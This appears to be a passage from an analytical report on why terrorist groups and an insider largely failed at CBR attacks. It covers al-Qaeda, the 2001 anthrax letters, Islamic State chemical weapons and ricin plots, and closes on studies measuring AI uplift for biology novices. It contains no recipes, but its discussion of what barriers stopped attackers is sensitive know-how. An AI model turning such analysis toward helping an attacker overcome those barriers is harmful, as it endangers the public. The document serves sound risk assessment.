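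Orton (2019), in *The Memoir of a British Spy in Al-Qaeda*, recounts that the tip that led to those arrests came from Dean. Orton wonders how Dean could recall whole conversations from 16 years earlier, but notes that Dean's two co-authors, both established terrorism journalists, corroborated key details of his career. Dean may not be a second, independent source on the plot, because the extracts from Suskind's book exposed him as a spy in 2006, which suggests that at least some of Suskind's information originally came from him. He may even be Ali, though Suskind places Ali in Pakistan and describes him as a CIA source, while Dean worked for the British.

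Richard Clarke, the former White House counterterrorism chief, did not believe the plot was as advanced as Suskind claimed. He told ABC News (*Questions Surround Alleged al Qaeda Cyanide Plot*, 2006) that such specific reports are usually made up, that al-Zawahiri was too isolated to control a cell in America, and that a team that was ready would have attacked. Law enforcement sources told ABC that senior al-Qaeda figures had discussed the plot in 2003, but that there was no evidence of a cell in the United States ready to carry it out. The Washington Times (2018), reviewing Dean's memoir, says that the weapon was never developed far enough to be deployed.

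The safest conclusion is that the plan existed, leaders discussed it and al-Zawahiri probably stopped it. Whether he gave up a working weapon is much less certain, and the case is good evidence of restraint only if he did.

Al-Zawahiri's reasons for cancelling the attack are also disputed. In Suskind's account, Vice President Cheney asked whether American pressure had forced the cancellation, or whether al-Zawahiri thought the attack too small to follow September 11. Mowatt-Larssen favours the second explanation and quotes al-Zawahiri as cancelling the attack for "something better", a phrase that also appears in George Tenet's memoir. Dean says al-Zawahiri feared the attack would help Washington justify its coming invasion of Iraq by seeming to prove that Saddam Hussein had armed al-Qaeda.

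Mowatt-Larssen's reading, that al-Zawahiri thought the attack too small, is plausible if al-Zawahiri had a realistic idea of the likely toll. Aum's nerve agent killed only 14 people in the Tokyo subway, and a similar result in New York might have looked like a failure to al-Qaeda's followers. Suskind describes American officials imagining as many deaths as on September 11. If al-Zawahiri expected that many, he is unlikely to have thought the attack too small.

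A later plot partly supports Dean's account. In 2004, according to Dass, al-Qaeda's head of external operations, Hamza al-Rabia, provided money and final approval for an attack in Bahrain with the same kind of weapon, which Bahraini security services thwarted with American help. By then the United States had already invaded Iraq, so the reason Dean gives no longer applied. Mowatt-Larssen could reply that al-Qaeda kept its highest standard for attacks on American soil, so the Bahrain plot does not settle the matter. Dean also seems to have infiltrated that plot, so both stories may depend on him. But if the approval was genuine, the leaders had no general objection to attacking with poison gas.

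The cancellation did not reassure American officials. In June 2003 the government warned of a high probability that al-Qaeda would attack with a weapon of mass destruction within two years, but no such attack came.

### Why a planner would choose a bomb

Al-Qaeda's planners had their own reasons to avoid these weapons, whatever their leaders thought. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a planner has one trained cell that can attack once. A familiar type of bomb has an 80 percent chance of working and would kill 50 people if it worked, an average of 40 deaths. An untried poison with a 10 percent chance of working would have to kill 400 people when it worked to match that average. That is nearly 30 times the death toll of Aum's subway attack.

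If an attack failed, the planner would probably also lose the cell, and the group might look incompetent. Bomb-makers can learn from many earlier attacks, including failed ones, while a cell trying a new poison has almost no experience to draw on. A student essay in E-International Relations cites a 2004 Congressional Research Service report, which found that conventional weapons were so much easier to use that small chemical or biological attacks were unlikely.

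Khalid Sheikh Mohammed seems to have reasoned this way about Padilla's plan for a dirty bomb, which he rejected as "a little too complicated". This is good evidence of preference because he turned the idea down before anyone had tried and failed to carry it out. Yet he also planned the September 11 attacks, which were extremely complicated, and Mowatt-Larssen argues that analysts who judged plots by their difficulty would have dismissed that one too. But those attacks used airliners, which already worked reliably, whereas al-Qaeda would have had to make a CBR weapon work itself.

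This preference is harder to reconcile with the years al-Qaeda spent on uranium and anthrax. One possible explanation is that bin Laden and al-Zawahiri wanted these weapons for future attacks, while Mohammed was organising more immediate ones. Mohammed, who claimed a part in the biological programme, could also have wanted anthrax eventually and used explosives until it was ready.

### Which explanations the evidence can separate

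Al-Qaeda's search for uranium more likely failed because of inability than disruption, since eight years of looking had produced nothing useful before the war began. Either explanation could fit the anthrax programme, because it is unclear what Sufaat had in his laboratory when the invasion came.

Choice matters most for crude poisons, the only CBR weapons that al-Qaeda could probably have used on a small scale. The leaders reportedly cancelled one gas attack and approved another within about two years, so they seem to have decided case by case rather than followed a rule against such weapons. Most cells apparently never asked for permission to use them, most likely because they preferred bombs, though cells that doubted they could make a poison would not have asked either.

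The years after 2004 reveal the least about why al-Qaeda did not attack with these weapons. It was in hiding and had lost many of its people, so inability and disruption had become almost the same thing. Quillen's suggestion that it was waiting patiently for the right moment looks less plausible now, since bin Laden died in 2011 and al-Zawahiri in 2022 without any such attack. But fear of retaliation would explain the absence of an attack as well as a lack of weapons would. Al-Qaeda also failed to repeat September 11 with conventional weapons, so at least part of the reason it never used CBR weapons in the United States is probably unrelated to the weapons themselves.

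## The 2001 anthrax letters: what an expert with laboratory access could do

In September 2001 someone posted anthrax bacteria to American newsrooms from a mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was an American government scientist who had spent his career on anthrax vaccines. Al-Qaeda was an obvious suspect because the letters carried the date of the September 11 attacks and the words "Death to America", but after about two years of work on anthrax it probably still had no strain it could use.

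### The toll and the bill

The sender posted two batches of letters. The first, postmarked 18 September, went to the New York Post and to Tom Brokaw of NBC News. An envelope probably also reached American Media, a publisher in Boca Raton, Florida, though investigators never found it. The second batch, postmarked 9 October, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) counted 22 cases of anthrax. Five of the eleven people with inhaled anthrax died, while all eleven with skin infections survived.

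None of the five people who died was a named addressee of the letters. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) lists them as Robert Stevens, a photo editor at American Media; Thomas Morris and Joseph Curseen, who worked at the Brentwood mail centre in Washington; Kathy Nguyen, a hospital employee in New York; and Ottilie Lundgren, a 94-year-old in Connecticut who probably caught anthrax from contaminated mail. Twelve of the 22 patients were mail handlers.

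Investigators found contamination in 35 postal facilities and commercial mailrooms. The Brentwood mail centre stayed shut for more than two years, and a second centre in New Jersey for almost three and a half. Researchers at Concordia University in Montreal estimated that decontaminating buildings cost about $320 million, according to CIDRAP News' *NEWS SCAN* (2012). Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011) gives an FBI estimate of $1 billion for the damage.

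The letters had even larger political effects. In CTC Sentinel, Bergen writes that they greatly influenced President Bush and his war cabinet, because they seemed to show that terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction in the United States. Vice President Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. An article for the Combating Terrorism Center puts American spending on biodefence since the attacks at about $60 billion, and Moodie (2009), in *Dangerous Weapons in Dangerous Hands*, cites estimates of $50 billion to $100 billion. The letters can't account for all of this spending, because September 11 and the Tokyo subway attack had also alarmed the government.

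### The case against Bruce Ivins

The FBI made preliminary inquiries into 1,040 people. For several years the best known of them was Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In 2007, after lengthy genetic analysis, the FBI traced the anthrax to a single flask at that institute. It cleared Hatfill because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the institute, had created and looked after the flask's contents.

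The investigators say they then ruled out everyone else who could have used the flask. Their case against Ivins was circumstantial. He had been alone in the laboratory late at night in the days before each mailing, which he did not usually do before or afterwards, and he could not explain why. His vaccine programme had seemed likely to close, and the attacks revived it. Post offices near his home had sold envelopes from the same batch as those used for the letters. The Princeton mailbox stood outside the offices of a sorority he had been obsessed with since college. He also had a habit of driving long distances to post packages under false names.

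The strongest evidence against Ivins is his access and his late nights. The sorority connection is weaker, because investigators who search decades of an eccentric man's life will probably find some odd link to almost any crime. Ivins denied involvement, and his family and some of his friends still insisted he was innocent when the case closed, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court heard the evidence. The government closed the investigation in February 2010, and the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation* repeated the finding that he had "acted alone".

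### What the science could not settle

The FBI had asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to review its laboratory methods. *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reported the review committee's main finding, that the scientific evidence could not by itself establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic similarities were consistent with the flask being the source, but the FBI had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising independently in another laboratory.

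The genetic match was based on four mutations that the FBI had found in the anthrax from the letters, according to CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011). The FBI looked for these mutations in samples of the same strain that it had collected from many laboratories. Of 947 samples tested, eight had all four, and all eight reportedly traced back to Ivins's flask. That is a fairly strong lead, but how strong depends on how well the FBI had assembled the collection, and the NRC committee found problems with the way it did so. The committee's chair said she could not put a number on the probability that the link was real.

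The committee took no view on anyone's guilt and did not see classified material. It also reported traces of the strain in samples from an overseas site, which its announcement did not name. The traces were inconsistent, which makes them weak evidence of a foreign source. The committee recommended further review.

The FBI replied that it had never relied on science alone. The *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches* attributed the outcome to "the totality of the investigative process" and pointed out that the committee had not examined the conventional police work. Investigators had used genetic evidence to link the spores to a flask, and interviews, alibis and records to link the flask to Ivins. The committee doubted that the first link was conclusive and did not test the second, so its finding and the FBI's reply can both be true.

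Congress's audit office found similar gaps three years later. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) criticised the FBI for how it gathered its samples and for not measuring the uncertainty in its results, but took no position on who sent the letters. According to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* (2014), a colleague of Ivins supplied two samples from the same vial, and one tested positive on every genetic test while the other was negative on all. The Justice Department counts the "questionable" samples Ivins gave investigators as a sign of guilt, but his colleague's results suggest that an innocent scientist's samples could also have confused the FBI.

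Ivins's lawyer, Paul Kemp, told PBS that investigators never had evidence that Ivins had prepared the anthrax, only that he had worked some unexplained overtime. Kemp said many scientists thought one person would not have had time to prepare it unseen in a building that was open every day. CBS News' *GAO Says FBI's Anthrax Investigation Was Flawed* (2014) reports that many of Ivins's co-workers were among the experts debating whether he could have done it.

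In 2011 a court-authorised panel, most of them psychiatrists, supported the FBI's case against Ivins. After studying his medical records, the panel wrote that he was "psychologically disposed to undertake the mailings" and had the motivation and the means, the Arizona Daily Star reported. A commentary in The Hospitalist objected that some of the experts had ties to government agencies, which created an appearance of bias, and cautioned readers against inferring a man's guilt from his distasteful traits. A psychiatric history can make the accusation more plausible but can't show that he posted the letters.

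Ivins is the most likely sender on the public evidence. It is somewhat more certain that the sender was some kind of insider, because the flask could be the right source even if the FBI picked the wrong person. The claim that he worked alone is the least certain, since it rests mainly on the absence of any sign of a helper.

### What an insider did not need

If the FBI is right, Ivins avoided most of the obstacles that had stopped al-Qaeda and Aum. Both groups failed to get a dangerous strain of anthrax, while he already had one in his laboratory. He needed no recruits, supplier or hidden laboratory. He also didn't need a cover story for handling dangerous organisms, because studying them was his job.

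He had also learned his trade without the secrecy that, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued, hampers learning in terrorist cells. He had worked among expert colleagues for more than 20 years, at public expense, and had to hide only the last few weeks of work.

He still had to work without a colleague noticing, which Kemp doubts anyone could have done. He also had to deliver the agent, and his career in vaccine research had prepared him less well for that than for the laboratory work. Access also made him easier to find afterwards. Once investigators believed that the anthrax came from one flask, they could narrow the suspects from over a thousand people to the few who had used it. An insider who hopes to keep his job and his freedom has reason to fear being traced this way, though it took the FBI six years to narrow the suspects that far.

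The largest remaining obstacle was probably the need for a willing expert, which had also hampered al-Zawahiri's search for a specialist. For an insider attack to happen, a qualified person must decide to carry it out for his own reasons, and few seem to do so.

### Why only five people died

The first letters told recipients to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible. The motives attributed to Ivins also suggest this. According to the panel in The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*, he wanted revenge, a greater sense of his own importance, and a future for his research. Fear alone might have been enough to save the vaccine programme.

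The second batch makes that reading harder to accept. Officials announced on 4 October that Stevens had anthrax, and he died the next day. The sender posted the letters to the senators between 6 and 9 October, so he very likely knew that the first batch had killed someone. This time he left out the advice about penicillin and wrote "You die now". He may not have wanted a massacre, but he was evidently willing to cause more deaths.

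Whatever the sender intended, his method limited the number of casualties, because a few letters to a few offices can reach only so many people and anthrax does not normally spread from one person to another. He may not have foreseen all the harm he did, since he had no obvious reason to attack postal workers.

Doctors were slow to diagnose the first cases. By the time they identified Stevens's illness, eight other people had symptoms, and some of the early patients had been told they had spider bites or other minor complaints. At the Senate, Daschle's staff opened his letter on 15 October, recognised the danger from the powder and promptly began taking antibiotics. Tests found traces of the bacteria in the noses of 28 people, but none of the 22 patients was a Senate office worker. The same letter had already passed through Brentwood, which stayed open until 21 October. Morris died that day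 and Curseen the next. The Senate and Brentwood workers may not have had the same exposure, but the contrast between them is the best evidence that early treatment saved lives.

It is harder to say how many cases the antibiotics prevented. Jernigan and colleagues report that about 32,000 people started antibiotics, that officials advised about 10,300 of them to continue for 60 days, and that no further cases appeared at the treated sites. But *Antimicrobial Postexposure Prophylaxis for Anthrax* (Shepard, Soriano-Gabarro and colleagues, 2002) reports that only 44 percent kept to the 60-day course, and only 21 percent at one New York postal facility. Either a shorter course was often enough, or many of those people would not have fallen ill anyway.

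Hospital care also helped. According to *Questionable Efficacy of Therapeutic Antibodies in the Treatment of Anthrax*, the 2001 patients with inhaled anthrax had the best survival rate on record, although five of the eleven died. Even if all 22 anthrax patients had died, the toll would have been less than half that of the Orlando shooting. The small number of letters was probably the main reason so few people died, and preventive antibiotics may have helped much more than hospital treatment.

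### Expertise as a barrier, or one expert as a threat

Moodie calls the letters the deadliest case of biological terrorism in history. If Ivins sent them, a man with two decades of practice in one of the country's best-equipped laboratories succeeded with anthrax where Aum Shinrikyo, a rich cult, and al-Qaeda, a determined terrorist network, failed. This supports the view that expertise is the decisive barrier, as does the Justice Department's description of Ivins as one of very few researchers in the country who could have done the work.

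The same facts also support the view that Aum failed more because of its own weaknesses than because the task was hard. One man with no organisation or special budget disrupted the mail, closed Senate offices and changed how the US government thought about terrorism. Moodie quotes David Relman, later vice-chair of the National Academies committee, as arguing that earlier small-group efforts were "far from representative" of what moderately well-informed groups could now do. In the same debate, Leitenberg doubted that terrorists would soon acquire advanced genetic engineering, whatever academic biologists could do.

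Doubts about the FBI's case weaken both lessons. The National Academies committee found it difficult to say what skills the sender needed, and KUNC's *FBI faulted for overstating science in anthrax case* (2011) reports that the committee disputed the claim that only Ivins had the specialised knowledge. If more people could have done it, expertise was a lower barrier than the FBI implied. And if Kemp is right that one person could not have done it unnoticed, the case does not show that one person is enough.

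Ivins had both expertise and access, so the case cannot show how much each mattered. Abdur Rauf had a doctorate in microbiology but found only a harmless culture for al-Qaeda. His failure suggests that skill is of little use without the organism, and that an insider is dangerous mainly because he has both. This matters for any claim that AI could replace an expert, because AI would not supply the organism.

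Deliberate attacks by experts with laboratory access appear to be very rare, even though the biodefence funding that followed the letters probably gave more scientists access to dangerous organisms. One expert may be able to carry out an attack alone, but only if they want to and their employer misses the signs.

There were warning signs about Ivins. He had sought psychiatric treatment by 1978, two years before he started at the Army's institute. The behavioural panel found that his history should have kept him from getting a security clearance or working with dangerous pathogens, Lawfare reported. The panel also found that the information was "readily available" to anyone who pursued it, according to Good Morning America. On clearance forms he put question marks beside questions about depression and multiple personality disorder, and nobody followed them up, according to NTI's *Risky Business*.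 His therapists sent letters that officials did not read because the letters were long and hard to decipher. The Army granted him a clearance in September 2004, the year the FBI first suspected him, and did not withdraw his access to the strain until November 2007, CBS News reported.

Such signs are clearer in hindsight. Many people have psychiatric treatment and harm nobody, and a rule that ended scientists' careers for it would discourage them from getting help. But Bunn and Sagan, in *Insider Threats*, describe biases that lead high-security organisations to play down the danger from their own trusted staff.

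*Lessons not learned* (Culp, 2013) argues that the lessons of the Ivins case were ignored. Within a year of the FBI naming Ivins, two expert panels had judged the existing checks on scientists who handle pathogens to be sufficient. In a later dispute over publishing research on H5N1 bird flu, Culp says, people considered only the terrorists who might read the papers and ignored the risk from those already working in the laboratories. He wants microbiologists to face the same scrutiny as scientists who work with nuclear weapons. The panels may have been judging better rules than the ones Ivins had passed under, since the Army began to require periodic reinvestigations in 2009. That requirement would have given the Army a reason to re-examine Ivins, whom it had employed since 1980.

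## Al-Qaeda in Iraq, the Islamic State and the ricin plots, 2003 to 2025

If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, he had a highly dangerous agent but no organisation. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq had a large insurgent network that was already building vehicle bombs, and in October 2006 it began adding chlorine, a less dangerous agent, to them.

The branch's founder, the Jordanian Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, had trained under Abu Khabab in Afghanistan, according to Dass. In April 2004 Jordan announced that it had stopped Zarqawi's network from attacking its intelligence headquarters with three truck bombs and up to 20 tons of chemicals, according to *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (2017) by Columb Strack, an analyst at the defence publisher Jane's. An American air strike killed Zarqawi in 2006, before the chlorine bombings began.

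### The chlorine bombings

Binder, Quigley and Tinsley (2018), in *Islamic State Chemical Weapons*, count about 20 of these bombings between October 2006 and June 2007. Most hit homes, markets and other public places. The early ones were poorly executed, but the bombers improved. In March 2007 they carried out two or three large attacks in Fallujah and Ramadi, one of which exposed as many as 300 civilians to the gas.

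The gas probably killed very few of the victims, if any. Strack concludes that adding chlorine made the bombs no more lethal. Charles Faddis, who headed the CIA's operations against the bombers, said that people were dying in the blasts and nobody was dying from the chlorine. Both are general judgements, and there is no reliable death toll for the whole campaign.

The chlorine frightened people, and it also made American forces more determined to find the bombers. The attacks stopped in 2007 after the arrest of a man Strack identifies as a key leader. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley suggest other causes. Iraq's government seems to have restricted chlorine supplies, which may have caused a cholera epidemic because the country needed chlorine to clean its water. Sunni tribes had also turned against al-Qaeda, and more American troops had arrived. The campaign ended soon after its most ambitious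 attacks, which points to disruption more than to a loss of interest.

The group then showed no sign of chemical weapons activity for about six years. In June 2013 Iraqi forces arrested five of its members who had set up three makeshift laboratories. A year later the group, now calling itself the Islamic State, captured Mosul and its university.

### What the Islamic State had

At its height the Islamic State ruled more people than live in New York City and could tax them. The best account of its weapons work comes from UNITAD, a United Nations team that gathered evidence of the group's crimes in Iraq for use in court. In June 2023 the team presented findings based partly on the group's payroll and other records. According to UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*, the committee that made the group's weapons had a budget of more than $1 million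 a month and over 1,000 fighters working in production. Those figures cover weapons of every kind, and the chemical programme had hundreds of people. The group advertised for scientists and attracted recruits from countries including the United States, France, Britain and Belgium.

Al-Zawahiri had spent years looking for a suitable microbiologist, whereas the Islamic State could take over a university's laboratories and advertise its vacancies.

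It is less clear how skilled its staff were. Some had reportedly worked on Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons, but Strack thinks their importance is sometimes overstated and that any such recruits had probably been junior. The best-known is Suleiman Daoud al-Afari, who helped to run the programme until American forces captured him in February 2016. Strack cites reports that he had been one of Saddam's weapons experts. Dass describes him as a geologist at the industry ministry who took the job for fear of losing his government salary. Dass's account relies on statements by al-Afari, who as a prisoner had good reason to play down his expertise and willingness. Still, nobody has shown that he was a senior weapons scientist.

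UNITAD found that the programme developed at least eight toxic substances and tested some of them on prisoners. Its factsheet, *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq*, says the group turned two of the eight into weapons, while UN News reported three. The eight included two toxins, ricin and botulinum toxin, and members had at least looked into anthrax. But UNITAD had found no evidence of a biological attack by the time of its presentation. Although the group had a university at its disposal, it seems to have relied on chemicals for usable weapons.

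### How often it used them, and how many people it hurt

In its first year the group mostly used industrial chemicals, especially chlorine. In July 2015 it fired mortar rounds containing sulfur mustard (mustard gas) at Kurdish forces near Hasakah in Syria. Strack calls it the first non-state group to have made a banned chemical warfare agent and delivered it by projectile. Laboratory analysis of samples from a later attack suggested that the group had made the mustard itself, rather than taking it from Saddam Hussein's old stocks as some had suspected.

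Estimates of the number of attacks vary widely:

| Source | Area | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Strack | Iraq and Syria | At least 76 recorded, many of them unverified |
| Binder, Quigley and Tinsley | Iraq and Syria | Possibly 37 |
| UNITAD | Iraq only | 13, plus 35 unconfirmed |

The UN figure may not be independent of Strack's. Dass divides the 76 into 48 attacks in Iraq and 28 in Syria, and UNITAD's 13 and 35 also add up to 48. The UN team leader also described the programme as the culmination of nearly two decades of jihadist experimentation, which is almost word for word what Strack had written six years earlier. UNITAD may therefore have started with the same list of reports and confirmed what it could. It was also more cautious in its factsheet than in its presentation, saying only that 12 of the 13 attacks "may" have happened.

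The remaining attack, on the town of Taza Khurmatu in northern Iraq on 8 March 2016, is the best documented. UNITAD visited the town, interviewed witnesses and collected medical evidence. The group fired 42 projectiles, at least 27 of which contained mustard agent. Two children died and thousands of people sought treatment.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty banning them, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Islamic State units used mustard gas in Marea, Syria, on 1 September 2015 (OPCW, 2024). Eleven people had symptoms, according to the Arms Control Association's *Islamic State Group Blamed for Chemical Attack in Syria*.

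Binder, Quigley and Tinsley found one confirmed death, a child in Marea in August 2015, and 39 probable injuries in the mustard attacks they could check. They left out reports with vague or inconsistent numbers, and their injury count is certainly too low if even a small share of the patients at Taza Khurmatu had been exposed. By December 2021 UNITAD had identified more than 3,000 victims of the chemical programme, according to Global Issues' *'Turning point' reached for survivors of ISIL crimes in Iraq*. A death toll misses most of the harm, because mustard wounds far more people than it kills even when states make it. A local judge blamed the Taza Khurmatu attack for cancers, miscarriages and lasting trauma in the town. But the mustard was a very weak means of killing. The Orlando gunman, who acted in the Islamic State's name, killed many times more people than the three whose deaths can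 be firmly attributed to the mustard.

The mustard was low-grade, and Strack found no public evidence that the group ever made a nerve agent. Al-Afari told an interviewer that the weapons were "more about creating horror" than about killing, and that he did not think their quality had ever made them very dangerous. He had reason to play them down, but the casualty figures support his account.

### How the programme ended

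American-led air strikes killed one of the programme's leading engineers in January 2015. Al-Afari's capture a year later did more damage. The group had hidden laboratories in residential parts of Mosul, but he gave his interrogators names and locations over about a month, and the coalition bombed the sites.

The effect was not immediate, as recorded attacks peaked in April 2016, two months after his capture. They became rarer as Iraqi forces closed in on Mosul, and the last recorded attack in Syria was in January 2017. Eleven of the twelve attacks recorded in Iraq that year were in Mosul. Strack takes this as a sign that the group had no other production site and could no longer get its weapons out of the city. The attacks stopped once the group lost Mosul in the summer of 2017.

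American officials believed a new chemical weapons cell was forming in the Euphrates valley. By that October, when Strack was writing, the cell had produced nothing visible. START has recorded no chemical, biological or radiological attack in Iraq or Syria since at least 2021.

Another reason may be that the Islamic State came to prefer drones. In early 2017 it began dropping explosives from cheap commercial models. Strack argues that these frightened soldiers and slowed their advance about as well as the chemicals had, without requiring scarce specialists or laboratories that attracted air strikes.

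### A hard case for the difficulty explanation

Secrecy, bad management and, in al-Qaeda's case, a lack of money could explain the earlier failures even if the science were not hard. The Islamic State had few of these problems, at least at first. If poverty and secrecy were what held terrorists back, it should have done far better than either earlier group.

The Islamic State repeatedly got through all four stages of an attack with an agent it had made itself, which neither al-Qaeda nor any of the small cells has done. Its attacks, like Aum's earlier ones with sarin, show that non-state groups can make and use chemical weapons. The evidence still supports the narrower claim that it is hard for such groups to kill large numbers of people with them.

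UNITAD found that the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, personally ordered the attack on Taza Khurmatu to cause as many casualties as possible, and approved bonuses for soldiers who used chemical weapons. In 2018, Binder, Quigley and Tinsley had suggested that the group's leaders might not have fully supported the chemical weapons programme. They had looked through more than 80 issues of its magazines and newsletter and found no mention of chemical weapons in any issue published close to 16 known attacks, although the same publications boasted about much smaller successes. UNITAD's documents are better evidence of the leaders' views and largely resolve that doubt, but the omission still needs explaining. The simplest explanation is probably that the group was disappointed with the results, which Binder, Quigley and Tinsley also suggest.

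Disruption is harder to rule out as an explanation. The programme lasted only about three years, and the coalition was bombing for nearly all of that time. When the group moved its laboratories into houses, it lost some of the ability to work openly that had distinguished it from Aum. With ten undisturbed years, it might have made better mustard agent and much more of it.

It is less obvious that the Islamic State would have made a nerve agent. Aum did so in secret within about a year because it had one properly trained chemist. The Islamic State had hundreds of people but apparently no equivalent, so the right specialist may matter more than the size of the staff. Alternatively, the group's commanders may have wanted something quickly for the battlefield and never seriously tried for anything harder, in which case its record is weaker evidence of the limits of its ability. The public evidence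 does not settle which explanation is right.

Ability also does not fully explain who uses these weapons. In *Islamic State and Al-Nusra*, Chapman (2017) compared the Islamic State with al-Nusra, then al-Qaeda's branch in Syria. He found that both groups could carry out basic chemical attacks and had the same religious and retaliatory justifications for them, but their patterns of use differed. The Islamic State hardly used chemicals outside Iraq and Syria. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley examined 77 international incidents associated with the group between May 2014 and January 2017, none of which involved a chemical bomb.

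Most of these findings have not been tested in court. UNITAD gave Iraq's judiciary a confidential report in October 2023. Its head told the Security Council that some lines of inquiry would be unfinished when its mandate was due to end in September 2024 (UN News, 2023).

### Three ricin plots

Small cells have mostly tried simpler weapons, and the toxin they have tried most often is ricin. Three ricin plots, spread over more than two decades, were broken up at different stages.

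In January 2003 British police raided a flat in north London after Algeria passed on information from a suspect it was questioning. They found instructions and some raw materials. An early test suggested that ricin was present, but government scientists found none. By then ministers had announced the discovery, and Colin Powell, the American Secretary of State, mentioned a British poison cell when he made the case for war with Iraq at the United Nations. The main suspect, an Algerian called Kamel Bourgass, stabbed a police officer to death during his arrest in Manchester and received a life sentence for the murder. In 2005 a jury convicted him of conspiring to cause a public nuisance with poisons or explosives, but could not agree on a charge of conspiracy to murder. It acquitted his four co-defendants. The plot had stopped before any poison was produced, and the conspiracy proved in court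 was much smaller than the one the public had heard about.

The Cologne plot got further. In June 2018 German police arrested Sief Allah H., a Tunisian supporter of the Islamic State, after intelligence services noticed his online purchases. He had already produced a small amount of ricin, according to Dass, and probably had materials for a bomb, but he had no working means of delivery. At least two people linked to the Islamic State had advised him over Telegram, one on the toxin and the other on explosives. In 2020 a court in Düsseldorf sentenced him to ten years in prison, and his wife later received eight.

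The Gujarat case has not reached a verdict. Mint's *3 arrested in Gujarat over major terror plot involving 'ricin' poison* reports that police in the Indian state, acting on a tip-off, stopped a doctor named Ahmed Mohiuddin Saiyed near a toll plaza in early November 2025 and found three pistols and ammunition in his car. They say he told them about the ricin under questioning, so they may have caught him because of the guns rather than the ricin. Police then searched his home in Hyderabad. According to Hindustan Times' *Ahmed Mohiyuddin Saiyed*, police said he was two stages short of producing ricin and had received about 150,000 rupees (some $1,700) for materials.

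Investigators also said that the raw materials they seized could have yielded enough toxin to kill many people. Saiyed had qualified in China but never passed the exam he needed to practise in India. Officers said he did not know where or when his handler, a man in Afghanistan linked to the Islamic State's branch there, wanted the toxin used.

India's National Investigation Agency took over the case in January 2026 and charged Saiyed and two other men that May. The agency says the handler had promised to make Saiyed the Islamic State's leader in South Asia, according to Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case*. A special court in Ahmedabad has since refused Saiyed bail, Gujarat Samachar reported on 10 August 2026. The judge reasoned that a doctor must have known how dangerous ricin is, and relied on India's anti-terrorism law, which makes bail very hard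 to get if the accusations appear true at first sight. The refusal is not a finding of guilt, and the claim about the two missing stages still comes only from the police.

### Large programmes and small cells

| Effort | People and money | What stopped it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine bombings, 2006–07 | An insurgent network; cost unknown | Arrests, short supplies, lost ground | About 20 attacks; deaths mostly or wholly from the blast |
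| Islamic State, 2014–17 | Hundreds of staff; part of a budget of over $1 million a month | Air strikes and the loss of Mosul | Dozens of reported attacks; few confirmed deaths |
| Britain, 2003 | One man convicted | Information from Algeria | No toxin |
| Cologne, 2018 | A couple with online advisers | Intelligence on purchases | A little toxin; no attack |
| Gujarat, 2025 | Three accused; about $1,700 for materials | A tip-off | Production unfinished, police say |

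The large programmes were easy to notice but hard to stop. The Islamic State held Mosul openly, and it took an army to drive it out. The cells had almost nothing to defend, so a single tip was enough to stop them. A small group has fewer members who might talk, but these cells could still be detected because they had to buy things and two of the three depended on handlers abroad. In Gujarat the plotters were also moving guns and cash, which brought them into contact with other people and gave the police more chances to find them.

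The list doesn't include plotters who gave up quietly, but it would probably include any cell that poisoned a crowd, because the victims would turn up in hospitals.

Meulenbelt and Nieuwenhuizen (2015), in *Non-State actors' pursuit of CBRN weapons*, argued that one person is unlikely to manage all the steps alone and needs a network to supply what he lacks. Handlers on Telegram try to provide such a network, and the Sydney plot of 2017 is a good test of how well it works. An Islamic State controller in Syria, who seems to have known the subject, sent two brothers written instructions and a video and answered their questions about a toxic gas. An Australian judge found that the gas would have been lethal in a confined space if they had made it as instructed. Yet Australian police said the brothers were still "a mile and a half away" from a working device when they were arrested.

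Going in person may not be enough either. Dass reports that Indonesian police believed men who had fought in Syria were behind a chlorine bomb left in a Jakarta shopping mall in 2015, and that the bomb failed to go off properly.

Dass expects most future attempts to come from small cells and individuals using crude agents. That seems right, since no jihadist group now holds anything like Mosul. Such attempts would probably kill few people, partly because such cells have lacked the expertise and access that Ivins had. Working alone, he killed more people than the Islamic State's whole programme is confirmed to have killed with mustard.

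## Experiments on whether AI helps novices with biology

An AI model can give anyone, at any hour, the kind of remote help that the Sydney plotters got from their controller in Syria. Several research groups have tried to measure how much this help benefits novices, meaning people with little or no laboratory experience.

The experiments compare people who have both AI and the internet with people who have only the internet. Textbooks, forums and videos already teach novices a great deal, so the second group is needed to measure what AI adds, which is called uplift. Participants write plans, answer test questions or work with harmless materials, and nobody makes a weapon.

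### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, ran some of the early trials itself, scoring people on written plans for acquiring a biological weapon. It found no measurable effect in 2024. With the Claude 4 models in 2025, people who had AI help scored notably higher than those without it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, note that this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

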